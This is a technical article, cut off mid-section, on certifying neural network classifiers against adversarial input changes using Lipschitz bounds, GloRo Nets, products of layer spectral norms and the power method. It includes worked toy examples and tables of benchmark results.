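# Global Lipschitz bounds by power iteration and the cost of certifying neural network predictions

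## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

Lipschitz certification is a method for proving that a neural network classifier will not change its prediction when its input changes slightly. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. It computes a score (or logit) for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The method uses an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Given that limit and the gap between the highest score and the others, one can calculate how far the input would have to move before another class could have the highest score.

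Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) named them and reported that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could produce large changes in a deep network's output. Biggio and colleagues independently found the same weakness in support vector machines and neural networks, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026). *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) still lists driving systems, content filters and face recognition among the exposed services. An attacker might put a sticker on a stop sign, or alter a face to pass for someone with access.

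Defenses without a proof have a poor record. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that, soon after ICLR 2018 announced its accepted papers, other researchers showed many of the proposed defenses to be inadequate. Testing covers only the attacks that researchers try, whereas a certificate covers every change to the input up to a stated size, including those made by attacks not yet invented.

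The usual measure of a change's size here is Euclidean, or ℓ2, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the input numbers. All inputs within distance ε of an input x form the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x. For images with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common choice of ε is 36/255, or about 0.141. A change of that size could move one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. It could also move all 3,072 color values of a 32-by-32 image by about two thirds of a step each, which nobody would see.

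Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier ε-locally robust at x if it makes the same prediction at every point within distance ε of x. No useful classifier has this property everywhere, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray observe in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). Right beside the boundary between two classes, a tiny change to the input can change the prediction, so robustness has to be proved separately for each input.

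Checking exactly whether a prediction is stable takes a lot of computation for each input. Brau and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete for common networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), which rules it out for real-time use on networks of any interesting size. The Lipschitz method is inexact and sometimes fails to certify a stable prediction. It is still sound, meaning that it never certifies an unstable prediction, provided the bound it uses is valid.

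### The certificate and its proof

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard condition: f is K-Lipschitz if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all u and v. For a differentiable function with a single output, the smallest such K is the maximum length of its gradient. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, while x² has none on the whole number line because its slope grows without limit.

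A prediction flips when one score overtakes another, so the quantity to control is the gap between two scores. Let j be the predicted class and i a competitor. The margin of j over i at x is f_j(x) − f_i(x). The margin Lipschitz constant K_ij is an upper bound on how fast that margin can change with the input, so that for every pair of inputs x and x′

|(f_j(x) − f_i(x)) − (f_j(x′) − f_i(x′))| ≤ K_ij ‖x − x′‖.

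If the margin at x exceeds εK_ij for every competing class i, the certificate guarantees that no input within ε of x gets a different prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. Take any x′ no farther than ε from x. By the definition of K_ij, the lead of j over i can shrink by at most εK_ij on the way from x to x′, and therefore

f_j(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ f_j(x) − f_i(x) − εK_ij.

The right-hand side is positive by assumption, so j still scores higher than i at x′. The same holds for every other class, so j has the highest score at x′. Since x′ was an arbitrary point of the ball, j has the highest score throughout the ball.

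The argument holds regardless of how an attacker finds x′ or of the network's internal structure. It compares x only with points in the ball around x, so a bound that holds within that ball (a local bound) is enough, but each input needs a new one. A global bound holds over the entire input space, so the same bound works for every input.

Turning the condition around gives the certified radius. The check passes for every ε smaller than

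r(x) = min over i ≠ j of (f_j(x) − f_i(x)) / K_ij.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) likewise treats the problem as a set of two-class contests and takes the smallest radius among them. The class with the second-highest score does not always set the radius. A class trailing the top score by 1 with a Lipschitz constant of 2 allows a radius of 0.5, while a class trailing by 2 with a constant of 10 allows only 0.2. The margin must be strictly larger than εK_ij because two scores may tie at exactly the radius.

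Coarser versions of the certificate are common in the literature. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove one that needs only a single constant L for the whole network, with all its scores taken together as one vector. Their certified radius is the margin over the runner-up divided by √2·L. The √2 enters because a difference of two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. Leino and colleagues instead use a separate constant K_i for each score and assume that the winning score falls as fast as it can while every rival rises as fast as it can, which replaces K_ij with K_i + K_j. This bound is valid but can be larger than necessary. If one score is 3x and the other 2x, the two rise together, so their difference changes at rate 1, while the sum of the constants is 5.

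A large margin alone is weak evidence that a prediction will survive small changes to the input. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. For an ordinary ResNet-56, a common image network, the margin starts at 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network built to have Lipschitz constant 1, the margin around the same image falls slowly, and the certified radius is about 0.24.

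The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction, and the true distance may be much larger. A failed check therefore shows only that this particular proof did not work. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* already observed in its analysis of layer bounds that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds do not imply that any do.

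### A network small enough to check by hand

For example, a toy network takes a pair of numbers (a, b) as input. The first layer multiplies them by the diagonal matrix diag(3, 2) and applies ReLU, giving h1 = max(0, 3a) and h2 = max(0, 2b). The two classes have scores y1 = h1 and y2 = 2.71, a constant. Neither score uses h2, so only a affects the prediction.

At the input (1, 0) the scores are 3 and 2.71, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.29. The margin is max(0, 3a) − 2.71. It changes by at most 3 per unit change in a, and a cannot change by more than the whole input does, so K = 3. The certified radius is therefore 0.29/3, or about 0.0967.

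The check does not certify the prediction at ε = 0.1, because 0.29 is less than 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This is correct, since the input (0.9, 0) is exactly 0.1 away and has scores of 2.7 and 2.71, which changes the prediction to class 2. At ε = 0.09, the check certifies the prediction because 0.29 is greater than 0.09 × 3 = 0.27.

In this network the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary, which lies at a = 2.71/3 ≈ 0.9033, because the margin falls at its maximum rate all the way from the input to the boundary. This rarely happens in real networks. Even here, the coarser √2 version certifies a smaller radius. The score vector as a whole also has Lipschitz constant 3, so that version certifies only up to 0.29/(3√2) ≈ 0.068 and would fail to certify the prediction at ε = 0.08, even though the prediction is stable there.

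### Building the check into the network

Leino and colleagues make the check part of the classifier. Their globally-robust network, or GloRo Net, keeps all the original scores and adds one more for an extra class, written ⊥. In the tighter of their two versions, with j again the class that the original network predicts, the extra score is

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + εK_ij).

The ⊥ score is the highest score that any rival could reach if the whole possible change in the margin favored that rival. If f_j(x) is larger, the margin over every rival i exceeds εK_ij, which is the certificate's condition, and the network returns class j. Otherwise the network returns ⊥, meaning it abstains. In the toy network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, the ⊥ score is 2.71 + 0.3 = 3.01, which is greater than the top class's score of 3, so the GloRo Net abstains.

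Because the check is written as a score, an ordinary classification loss can train the network to pass it. ⊥ is never the correct label of a training example, so the loss penalizes the network at each example unless it predicts the correct class by a large enough margin to certify the prediction. Three years before the GloRo Net, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained with a Lipschitz bound by adding √2·εL to the score of every wrong class. The GloRo Net leaves those scores unchanged, so it avoids penalizing classes whose boundaries are far from the example.

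Abstaining also allows a guarantee about the whole classifier. Leino and colleagues call a model ε-globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different real classes, though one or both may get ⊥. A GloRo Net has this property when its check is set at ε/2. An ordinary classifier cannot have it because its classes touch at the boundary.

To see why half is enough, take two inputs u and v at most ε apart and suppose that neither gets ⊥. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so the certificates at u and v guarantee that the original network predicts both u's class and v's class there. The network makes only one prediction at the midpoint, so the two classes are the same. In the toy network with ε = 0.1, the check at 0.05 requires a margin above 0.15. The network then abstains when a lies between about 0.853 and 0.953, a strip 0.1 wide that separates the two classes.

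A model that abstained on every input would satisfy the definition too, so global robustness is useful only if the model is also accurate. The harm an abstention does depends on what happens next. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for a content filter, a second proof of identity for a face or voice login, and a safe stop for a vehicle. These fallbacks are tolerable when refusals are rare, but refusals may not be rare. One of their detectors, which relies on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant near each input, refused 93.6% of clean inputs at a radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 network, and 32.2% after training on adversarial examples.

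Their work also addresses deployment, where a system receives only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The check still helps in this case. If the altered input lies within ε of a clean original and gets a different prediction, then the ε-ball around the altered input contains the original, so a sound check cannot certify the altered input at ε and a GloRo Net will abstain on it.

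### Counting what a classifier can certify

The standard measure is verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given ε. Some papers, including *LipNeXt*, call it certified robust accuracy. VRA cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The table compares the GloRo Nets of 2021 with LipNeXt, a more recent design whose layers all have Lipschitz constant 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while ImageNet and its reduced version, Tiny-ImageNet, contain photographs in many more classes than CIFAR-10.

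| Network | Test set | ε | Clean accuracy | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net (2021) | MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| GloRo Net (2021) | MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| GloRo Net (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| GloRo Net (2021) | Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

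The two CIFAR-10 rows are not directly comparable, since Hu and colleagues trained theirs with extra computer-generated images, but they still show clear progress over five years. Leino and colleagues report that a network of the same layout, trained normally rather than for robustness, reached 85.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a VRA of zero.

VRA understates a network's robustness, because some correct predictions are stable even though the check cannot prove it. Attacks give an upper bound. When Leino and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with a standard search method, it kept 69.2% accuracy, so the share of test images it classifies both correctly and stably is between its VRA of 58.4% and 69.2%.

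Computing VRA requires the true labels of the test inputs, which are not available when the network is in use. A certificate alone proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network classifies a truck as a ship with a wide enough margin, the certificate guarantees only that it will classify every input in the ball as a ship.

The argument so far takes K as given. K can be read off the first layer of the toy network, but for a network with millions of weights it has to be calculated from the layers. If the calculated K is too large, the certified radius shrinks and some predictions lose their certificates, but the remaining certificates are still true. If K is too small, the check can pass when it should fail. For the toy network at (1, 0), any value below 2.9 would certify the prediction at ε = 0.1, although moving the input to (0.9,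 0) flips it. The calculation therefore has to guarantee that K is not too small.

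## Bounding the whole network by multiplying layer norms

A neural network is a chain of layers, each a far simpler function than the whole. The usual way to get a global bound is to compute a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiply them. If none of these constants is too small, neither is their product, so the certificate is sound. But the product may be far too large, and in 2018 two groups of researchers reported that it certified very little. The GloRo Nets of 2021 nevertheless certify their predictions with this product.

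### The norm of a linear layer

A dense layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants called biases. For two inputs x and x′ the biases cancel, so the outputs differ by W(x − x′). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector:

‖W‖ = max over v ≠ 0 of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖.

This number is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value. W turns the sphere of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the largest singular value is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. For a diagonal matrix, the half-axes lie along the coordinate axes, so the spectral norm of diag(3, 2) is 3. For most matrices, the norm is harder to see from the entries. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has no entry above 1, but its spectral norm is about 1.618. For the large matrices in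 real networks, GloRo Nets compute the norm iteratively with the power method.

### Why the constants multiply

Suppose that a layer h₁ has Lipschitz constant L₁ and that the next layer, h₂, has constant L₂. Then for any two inputs

‖h₂(h₁(x)) − h₂(h₁(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖h₁(x) − h₁(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − x′‖.

The first step applies the constant of h₂ to the points h₁(x) and h₁(x′), and the second applies the constant of h₁ to x and x′. So L₂L₁ is a Lipschitz bound for the two layers together. Repeating the argument for each further layer gives the product of all the constants as a bound for the whole network.

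Errors in the layer bounds also multiply. If each of ten layers has a bound 20% above its true Lipschitz constant, the product of the bounds is about 6 times the product of the true constants.

### What each kind of layer contributes

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. Each output is a weighted sum of inputs, so the layer is a linear map and its Lipschitz constant is again the spectral norm of a matrix. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues trained, the kernel has only 864 weights, but the matrix has 32,768 rows and 3,072 columns, and nearly all its entries are zero. The kernel's norm can be smaller than the matrix's. For example, a kernel (1, 1) that adds neighboring numbers has norm √2, but it doubles a long constant signal everywhere except perhaps at the ends, so its norm as a linear map is close to 2.

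Activation functions sit between the linear layers. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers farther apart. MinMax, the activation in the best GloRo Nets, also has constant 1. It takes neurons in pairs and outputs each pair with the larger value first. If a pair has the same order in two inputs, sorting preserves the distance between them, and if the orders differ, sorting reduces it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart, but both become (1, 0).

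Luo and colleagues work out the Lipschitz constants of other common activations and correct two that earlier papers had put at 1. Sigmoid has constant 1/4 and softmax 1/2, so the earlier values gave valid bounds that were looser than necessary. Underestimating a constant would be worse, because the product could then be too small to be a valid bound. This could happen with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, if someone counted its constant of about 1.13 as 1.

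Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel of a layer's output. During training, the scale depends on the other examples in the batch, but afterwards the shift and scale are constants. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest value of |γ|/σ over the channels, where γ is a channel's learned scale and σ is the stored standard deviation that the layer divides by. A channel that hardly varied in training can make it large. For example, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 give a factor of 10.

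Residual blocks are harder to bound tightly. A residual block outputs x + φ(x), where x is its input and φ is its branch. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so if the branch has constant c, the block has a bound of 1 + c. This bound is tight only if a change in the input can change the branch's output in the same direction and by c times as much. For twenty blocks whose branches each have a constant of 0.5, the product of the bounds is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

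*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) avoids this by making the branch linear and putting the activations between the blocks. The block then computes x + Wx = (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix. Its exact Lipschitz constant is ‖I + W‖, which is never more than 1 + ‖W‖ and may be much less. If W is −0.5 times the identity, the block halves its input and has constant 0.5, while the general rule would give 1.5. A single convolution could compute the same function as the block, but the skip connection helps gradients travel through a deep network, so the block trains differently.

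Some layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so multiplying layer constants gives no finite bound for a network that contains them. Luo and colleagues note that standard self-attention, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, is one such layer, because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* tried several replacements for attention that do have finite constants, and none certified as well as its residual design.

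### Margin constants from the last layer

The certificate needs the margin Lipschitz constant K_ij for each pair of classes. Let h(x) be the vector that enters the last layer, and let w_j and w_i be the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the scores of classes j and i. Then

f_j(x) − f_i(x) = (w_j − w_i) · h(x) + b_j − b_i.

So the margin is itself the output of a small linear layer whose matrix has one row, w_j − w_i. The spectral norm of a single row is its length. Every earlier layer contributes its constant as before, which gives

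K_ij = ‖w_j − w_i‖ × (product of the constants of all earlier layers).

In the toy network of the previous section, the last layer has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Their difference has length 1 and the first layer has norm 3, so K = 3 × 1 = 3, which matches the value found by inspection in that section.

Subtracting one class's row from the other's before taking the norm can give a much smaller bound. Suppose that two classes have the rows (3, 1) and (3, 0), so their outputs respond almost alike. The difference between the rows has length 1. Adding the two separate constants would give about 6.2, and the √2 version of the certificate, which uses the norm of the whole last layer, would give about 6.1. Subtracting first takes little extra computation because all pairs of classes share the same product of earlier norms.

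### Why the product is too large

Suppose the first layer is diag(3, 1) and the second is diag(1, 3). Each has norm 3, so the product of the norms is 9. But together they send (a, b) to (3a, 3b), which has norm 3, because the layers stretch different coordinates and neither coordinate is stretched twice. For two linear layers, the product of the norms is exact only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second stretches most.

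Activation functions also loosen the bound. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gives the example of the absolute value |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a first layer that produces x and −x and a second that adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because it allows for both ReLUs being active at once, although at most one is active for any given x.

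Rewiring the network does not help, as Huster and colleagues prove for the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. They show that along any line through the input space, the total size of the changes in a ReLU network's slope, plus the sizes of the slope at the two far ends, is at most twice the layer product. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and the product is at least 2. A sine wave also has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope never stops changing, so approximating it ever more closely over the whole line requires an ever larger product.

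Their step from ℓ∞ to Euclidean distance is weaker because it assumes that the spectral norm never exceeds the ℓ∞ norm. This is false in general. For example, a column with entries 1 and 1 has ℓ∞ norm 1 and spectral norm √2. For |x| and a single hidden layer, however, a direct argument gives the same lower bound. Far to the right, only units with positive input weights are active, and the products of their input and output weights must sum to the slope of 1. Far to the left, the products for the remaining units must sum to −1. The absolute values of all these products therefore total at least 2, and the product of the two layers' norms is at least that total.

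MinMax removes the problem in this case. It turns x and −x into |x| and −|x|, and a last layer with weights ½ and −½ gives |x|. The two layers' norms are √2 and 1/√2, and their product is exactly 1. Huster and colleagues had called for networks that could represent any function of a given Lipschitz constant with a tight bound, and the search for such networks led to sorting activations like MinMax. GloRo Nets reached a VRA of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 with MinMax, but at most 51.0% with ReLU. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, switching from MinMax to ReLU lowered the VRA from 62.8% to 51.9%.

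One can also improve the calculation and leave the network alone. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), which calls the layer product cheap but typically loose, describes SeqLip, a method that takes into account how the stretched directions of neighboring layers line up. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use a different idea. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so two layers W and G with a ReLU between them split into a linear part, ½GWx, and a remainder, ½G|Wx|. Bounding the parts separately gives

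½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖,

which is never more than ‖G‖‖W‖, because ‖GW‖ is not. For diag(3, 1) followed by a ReLU and diag(1, 3) it gives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, between the true 3 and the product's 9. For the ReLU network that computes |x|, GW is zero and the bound is exactly 1.

### Global and local bounds

All these bounds are global, but a network may be much flatter near a particular input than elsewhere. For example, at the input (−1, 0) the toy network's scores are 0 and 2.71, so it predicts class 2 with a margin of 2.71. For ε = 1 the global check fails, because 2.71 is less than 1 × 3. But everywhere in the ball of radius 1 around this input, the first coordinate is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the margin does not change. The local Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, and a check that used it would certify the prediction.

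Finding the exact local Lipschitz constant is computationally hard in general, so practical methods look for an upper bound or only estimate the constant. CLEVER, for instance, samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to the largest gradient norm, but this estimate is not a proven upper bound.

### The case against global bounds

Huster and colleagues objected that layer products certify far less than a global Lipschitz constant could in principle. They prove that if inputs of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly, even after any change smaller than c/2. They found that 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another digit, so a global constant could in principle certify 95% of the images at a radius of about 2.

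To test it, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST and penalized the product of its two layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty at first enlarged the region they could certify, but later it reduced accuracy and no longer enlarged the region. The same happened on the training images, so poor generalization alone could not explain it. Adding layers improved the results only slightly.

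Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, measured the problem on networks not trained to have small norms. They compared the radius from the layer product with the radius from their own method, Fast-Lin, which bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions for the given input. An attack gave an upper limit on the true distance to the decision boundary. The table shows average ℓ2 distances over 100 test images, with a randomly chosen class as the attacker's target.

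| Network | Layer product | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.633 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.439 | 2.039 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.059 | 0.973 |

The layer product's radius is about a fifth of the attack distance on the smallest network and less than 1/3000 of it on the deepest. The decline is uneven. On a four-layer MNIST network, with the least likely class as the target, the layer product certified an average radius of 0.237, compared with 0.207 for Fast-Lin. But the layer product was useless on the deep networks, and Weng and colleagues concluded that it is usually too loose for practical use.

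### The reply: a global constant can be enough in principle

Leino and colleagues answered with a theorem about two-class networks that predict by the sign of a single score. If the local constants of such a network f certify every input in a finite set S at radius ε, then there is a classifier g that makes the same predictions on S and whose global constant certifies every input in S at the same radius.

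The proof starts from the fact that two inputs are more than 2ε apart if f is stable within ε of each and predicts different classes for them. This follows from the same midpoint argument used to show that a GloRo Net is globally robust.

Next, divide the input space into cells, one for each input in S, so that each cell contains the points closer to its own input than to any other in S. This is a Voronoi tessellation. Some walls between cells separate inputs with different predictions. Call the union of those walls B, and let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of B. The new classifier is

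g(x) = ± d(x)/ε,

with the sign that f gives to the input whose cell contains x. On a line, with a negative input at 0, a positive one at 3 and ε = 1, the wall is at 1.5 and g(x) is simply x − 1.5.

The global Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. If two points are on the same side of B, their distances to B differ by at most the distance between the points. If they are on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses B, so their distances to B add up to at most the segment's length. Dividing by ε gives the bound in both cases.

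The margins still need to be checked. Let x be any point on B. It is equally far from two inputs in S with different predictions, and no other input in S is closer. Those two inputs are more than 2ε apart, so by the triangle inequality x is more than ε from each of them, and hence from all of S. Every input p in S therefore has d(p) > ε and |g(p)| > 1. Since ε times the global constant is at most 1, the certificate's condition holds with the strict inequality it requires. The printed proof by Leino and colleagues uses only a separation of "at least ε", which by this argument would guarantee a distance of only ε/2 from B. Using the full separation of more than 2ε, which they prove as a lemma, fixes this step.

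The theorem shows that a global constant need not certify fewer points than local ones. It proves only that a suitable function exists, much as Huster and colleagues had done three years earlier, and both constructions rely on the distance between classes. The function g is in effect a nearest-neighbor classifier that has memorized S. The proof does not establish how well g would classify new images, and Huster and colleagues expected their own function to generalize poorly. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a network like g, and that even if it did, the layer product might overstate the network's constant. For example, the function |x| has constant 1, but the ReLU network that computes it has a product of 2. The theorem therefore does not answer the main complaint of 2018, which only measurements on trained networks could do.

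### What the bounds measured in 2021

Training a GloRo Net to pass its own check also lowers the layer product. Leino and colleagues measured a global upper bound of 54,000 for an ordinary MNIST network and 2.3 for a GloRo Net. At ε = 1.58, a prediction would need a margin of about 85,000 to pass in the ordinary network, compared with 3.6 in the GloRo Net.

To see how loose each bound was, they also searched for pairs of inputs between which the margin changed as fast as possible. The rate of change between any two inputs is a lower bound on the true constant. For the ordinary MNIST network, the search found a rate of 140, so the layer product may have overstated the constant by a factor of almost 400. But the margin really did change quickly between some inputs, and even a perfect global bound would have required a margin above 220 to certify a prediction for at least one pair of classes.

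The two figures were much closer for the GloRo Nets. The last column gives the average steepness that a similar search found inside the ε-balls around test images.

| Test set | Upper bound | Steepest found anywhere | Ratio | Average steepest near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

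The true constants lie between the second and third columns. The gap widens on larger images, perhaps partly because the search gets harder as the number of pixels grows. Leino and colleagues estimated that using 11.0 instead of 15.8 on CIFAR-10 would have raised VRA from 58% to 64%. The 64% is not a certified result, since nobody has shown that 11.0 is a valid bound.

These measurements answer much of the 2018 objection. Weng and colleagues tested networks trained without regard to the layer product, and their objection holds for such networks. Huster and colleagues penalized the product directly and still got poor results, but a fixed penalty pushes the norms down whether or not certifying an example requires it. The GloRo loss instead compares the bound with each example's margin.

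### What local bounds still add

The last column of the table suggests that networks trained with a global bound remain much flatter near real images than the bound allows. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to tighten the bound with little computation. For each input, the method computes a range for every neuron's value before the ReLU that holds throughout the ε-ball. If that value cannot rise above zero, the neuron's output is zero everywhere in the ball, so the method deletes its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced norms is never larger than the global product.

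In the toy network at (−1, 0), this step removes the only neuron that affects the score, and the bound drops from 3 to 0. To delete more rows and columns in real networks, Huang and colleagues capped each ReLU at a learned ceiling, above which its output is also constant, and added a training reward for neurons that stay constant. They could then delete more than 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, they reached 54.3% VRA with ReLU and 60.7% with a capped version of MinMax, about 3 and 2 percentage points above GloRo Nets with the same kinds of activation.

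But a local bound does not guarantee a better result. The GloRo Nets of Leino and colleagues had higher VRA on every test set than BCP, an earlier training method based on local bounds. On CIFAR-10, for example, they reached 58.4% against BCP's 51.3%. Much of that lead came from using MinMax where BCP used ReLU. With ReLU in both, the GloRo Net was ahead on MNIST at ε = 1.58 (51.9% against 47.9%), about level on CIFAR-10 (51.0% against 51.3%) and behind on Tiny-ImageNet (15.6% against 20.1%).

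More recent measurements also depend on the task. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a network of dense layers trained by the GloRo method on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.141, the global check certified 46.1% of the test images, and attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor refuted. Murray takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose for this network. Some of those images may be unstable in ways the attacks missed, so a tighter bound could certify at most another 20.5% of the test images.

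Murray also ran DeepPoly, a verifier that, like Fast-Lin, computes linear bounds on every neuron for each input, on five image networks trained by the GloRo method. DeepPoly's task was easier because it only had to prove stability within a small cube that fits inside the ε-ball. Without accounting for rounding errors, it reached 41.3% VRA on CIFAR-10, against 36.0% for the global bound. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it reached only 49.4%, against 79.5%. The comparison favors the global bound because GloRo trains networks to pass that check, not DeepPoly's.

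## The power method on one layer

The layer product needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix in the network. For large matrices no finite sequence of arithmetic operations gives that norm exactly, a consequence of Abel's theorem on polynomial equations, as *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) notes. Every algorithm for it therefore approximates. The power method, which Müntz and von Mises developed in the early 20th century, is among the simplest. It multiplies a vector by the matrix W and its transpose Wᵀ over and over, until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most:

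1. Draw a random vector v with one entry for each of the layer's inputs, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv.
3. Compute Wᵀu.
4. Divide Wᵀu by its length. The result is the new v.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as required, then report the length of Wv.

The scaling in step 4 changes the length of v but not its direction. Without it, v could grow too large to represent. For example, if W has norm 3, each iteration would make v up to nine times longer, and after 41 iterations its entries could exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number.

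W stretches no vector by more than a factor of its spectral norm, so in exact arithmetic the reported length never exceeds that norm. Until the method converges, the length is usually less than the norm, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

### Why the estimate converges

The singular value decomposition of any matrix W gives perpendicular input directions q₁, q₂, … and perpendicular output directions p₁, p₂, …, all of length 1, such that W turns each q_i into σ_i p_i and Wᵀ turns each p_i into σ_i q_i. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. One iteration applies W and then Wᵀ, so it multiplies the part of v along q_i by σ_i².

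Write the starting vector as the sum of c_i q_i. After k iterations, and before any scaling, the vector is the sum of c_i σ_i^(2k) q_i. The part along q₁ grows fastest, so v turns towards q₁. To get the estimate s_k, apply W once more and divide by the vector's length:

s_k² = Σ c_i² σ_i^(4k+2) / Σ c_i² σ_i^(4k).

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, in which σ_i² has weight c_i² σ_i^(4k). Each iteration multiplies that weight by σ_i⁴, which shifts the average towards the largest value, so the estimate never decreases.

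Subtracting the average from σ₁² gives the error:

σ₁² − s_k² = Σ c_i² σ_i^(4k) (σ₁² − σ_i²) / Σ c_i² σ_i^(4k).

The term for σ₁ drops out of the numerator. Once the smaller singular values have faded, only the term for σ₂ matters, and the error is close to

(c₂/c₁)² (σ₂/σ₁)^(4k) (σ₁² − σ₂²).

In the long run, each iteration multiplies the error of the squared estimate by (σ₂/σ₁)⁴. Textbooks usually give the factor as (λ₂/λ₁)², for a symmetric matrix A with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. These agree because the power method on a layer is the textbook method with A = WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values.

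The table shows the power method on the first layer of the toy network, diag(3, 2). The starting vector is (1, 1)/√2, 45° from the top direction (1, 0).

| Iterations | v | Angle to the top direction | Estimate s_k | 9 − s_k² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 45.0° | 2.550 | 2.500 |
| 1 | (0.914, 0.406) | 24.0° | 2.859 | 0.825 |
| 2 | (0.981, 0.194) | 11.2° | 2.969 | 0.188 |
| 3 | (0.996, 0.087) | 5.0° | 2.994 | 0.038 |
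| 4 | (0.999, 0.039) | 2.2° | 2.999 | 0.008 |

The predicted factor for the estimate's error is (2/3)⁴, or about 0.198, per iteration. The first iteration multiplies the error by 0.33, but the third multiplies it by 0.204. The vector's angle from the correct direction shrinks more slowly, by a factor that approaches 4/9 per iteration. The estimate converges faster because the weights in the average are squares, so a small error in the angle produces an error in the estimate proportional to the square of that angle.

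### When the top singular values are close together

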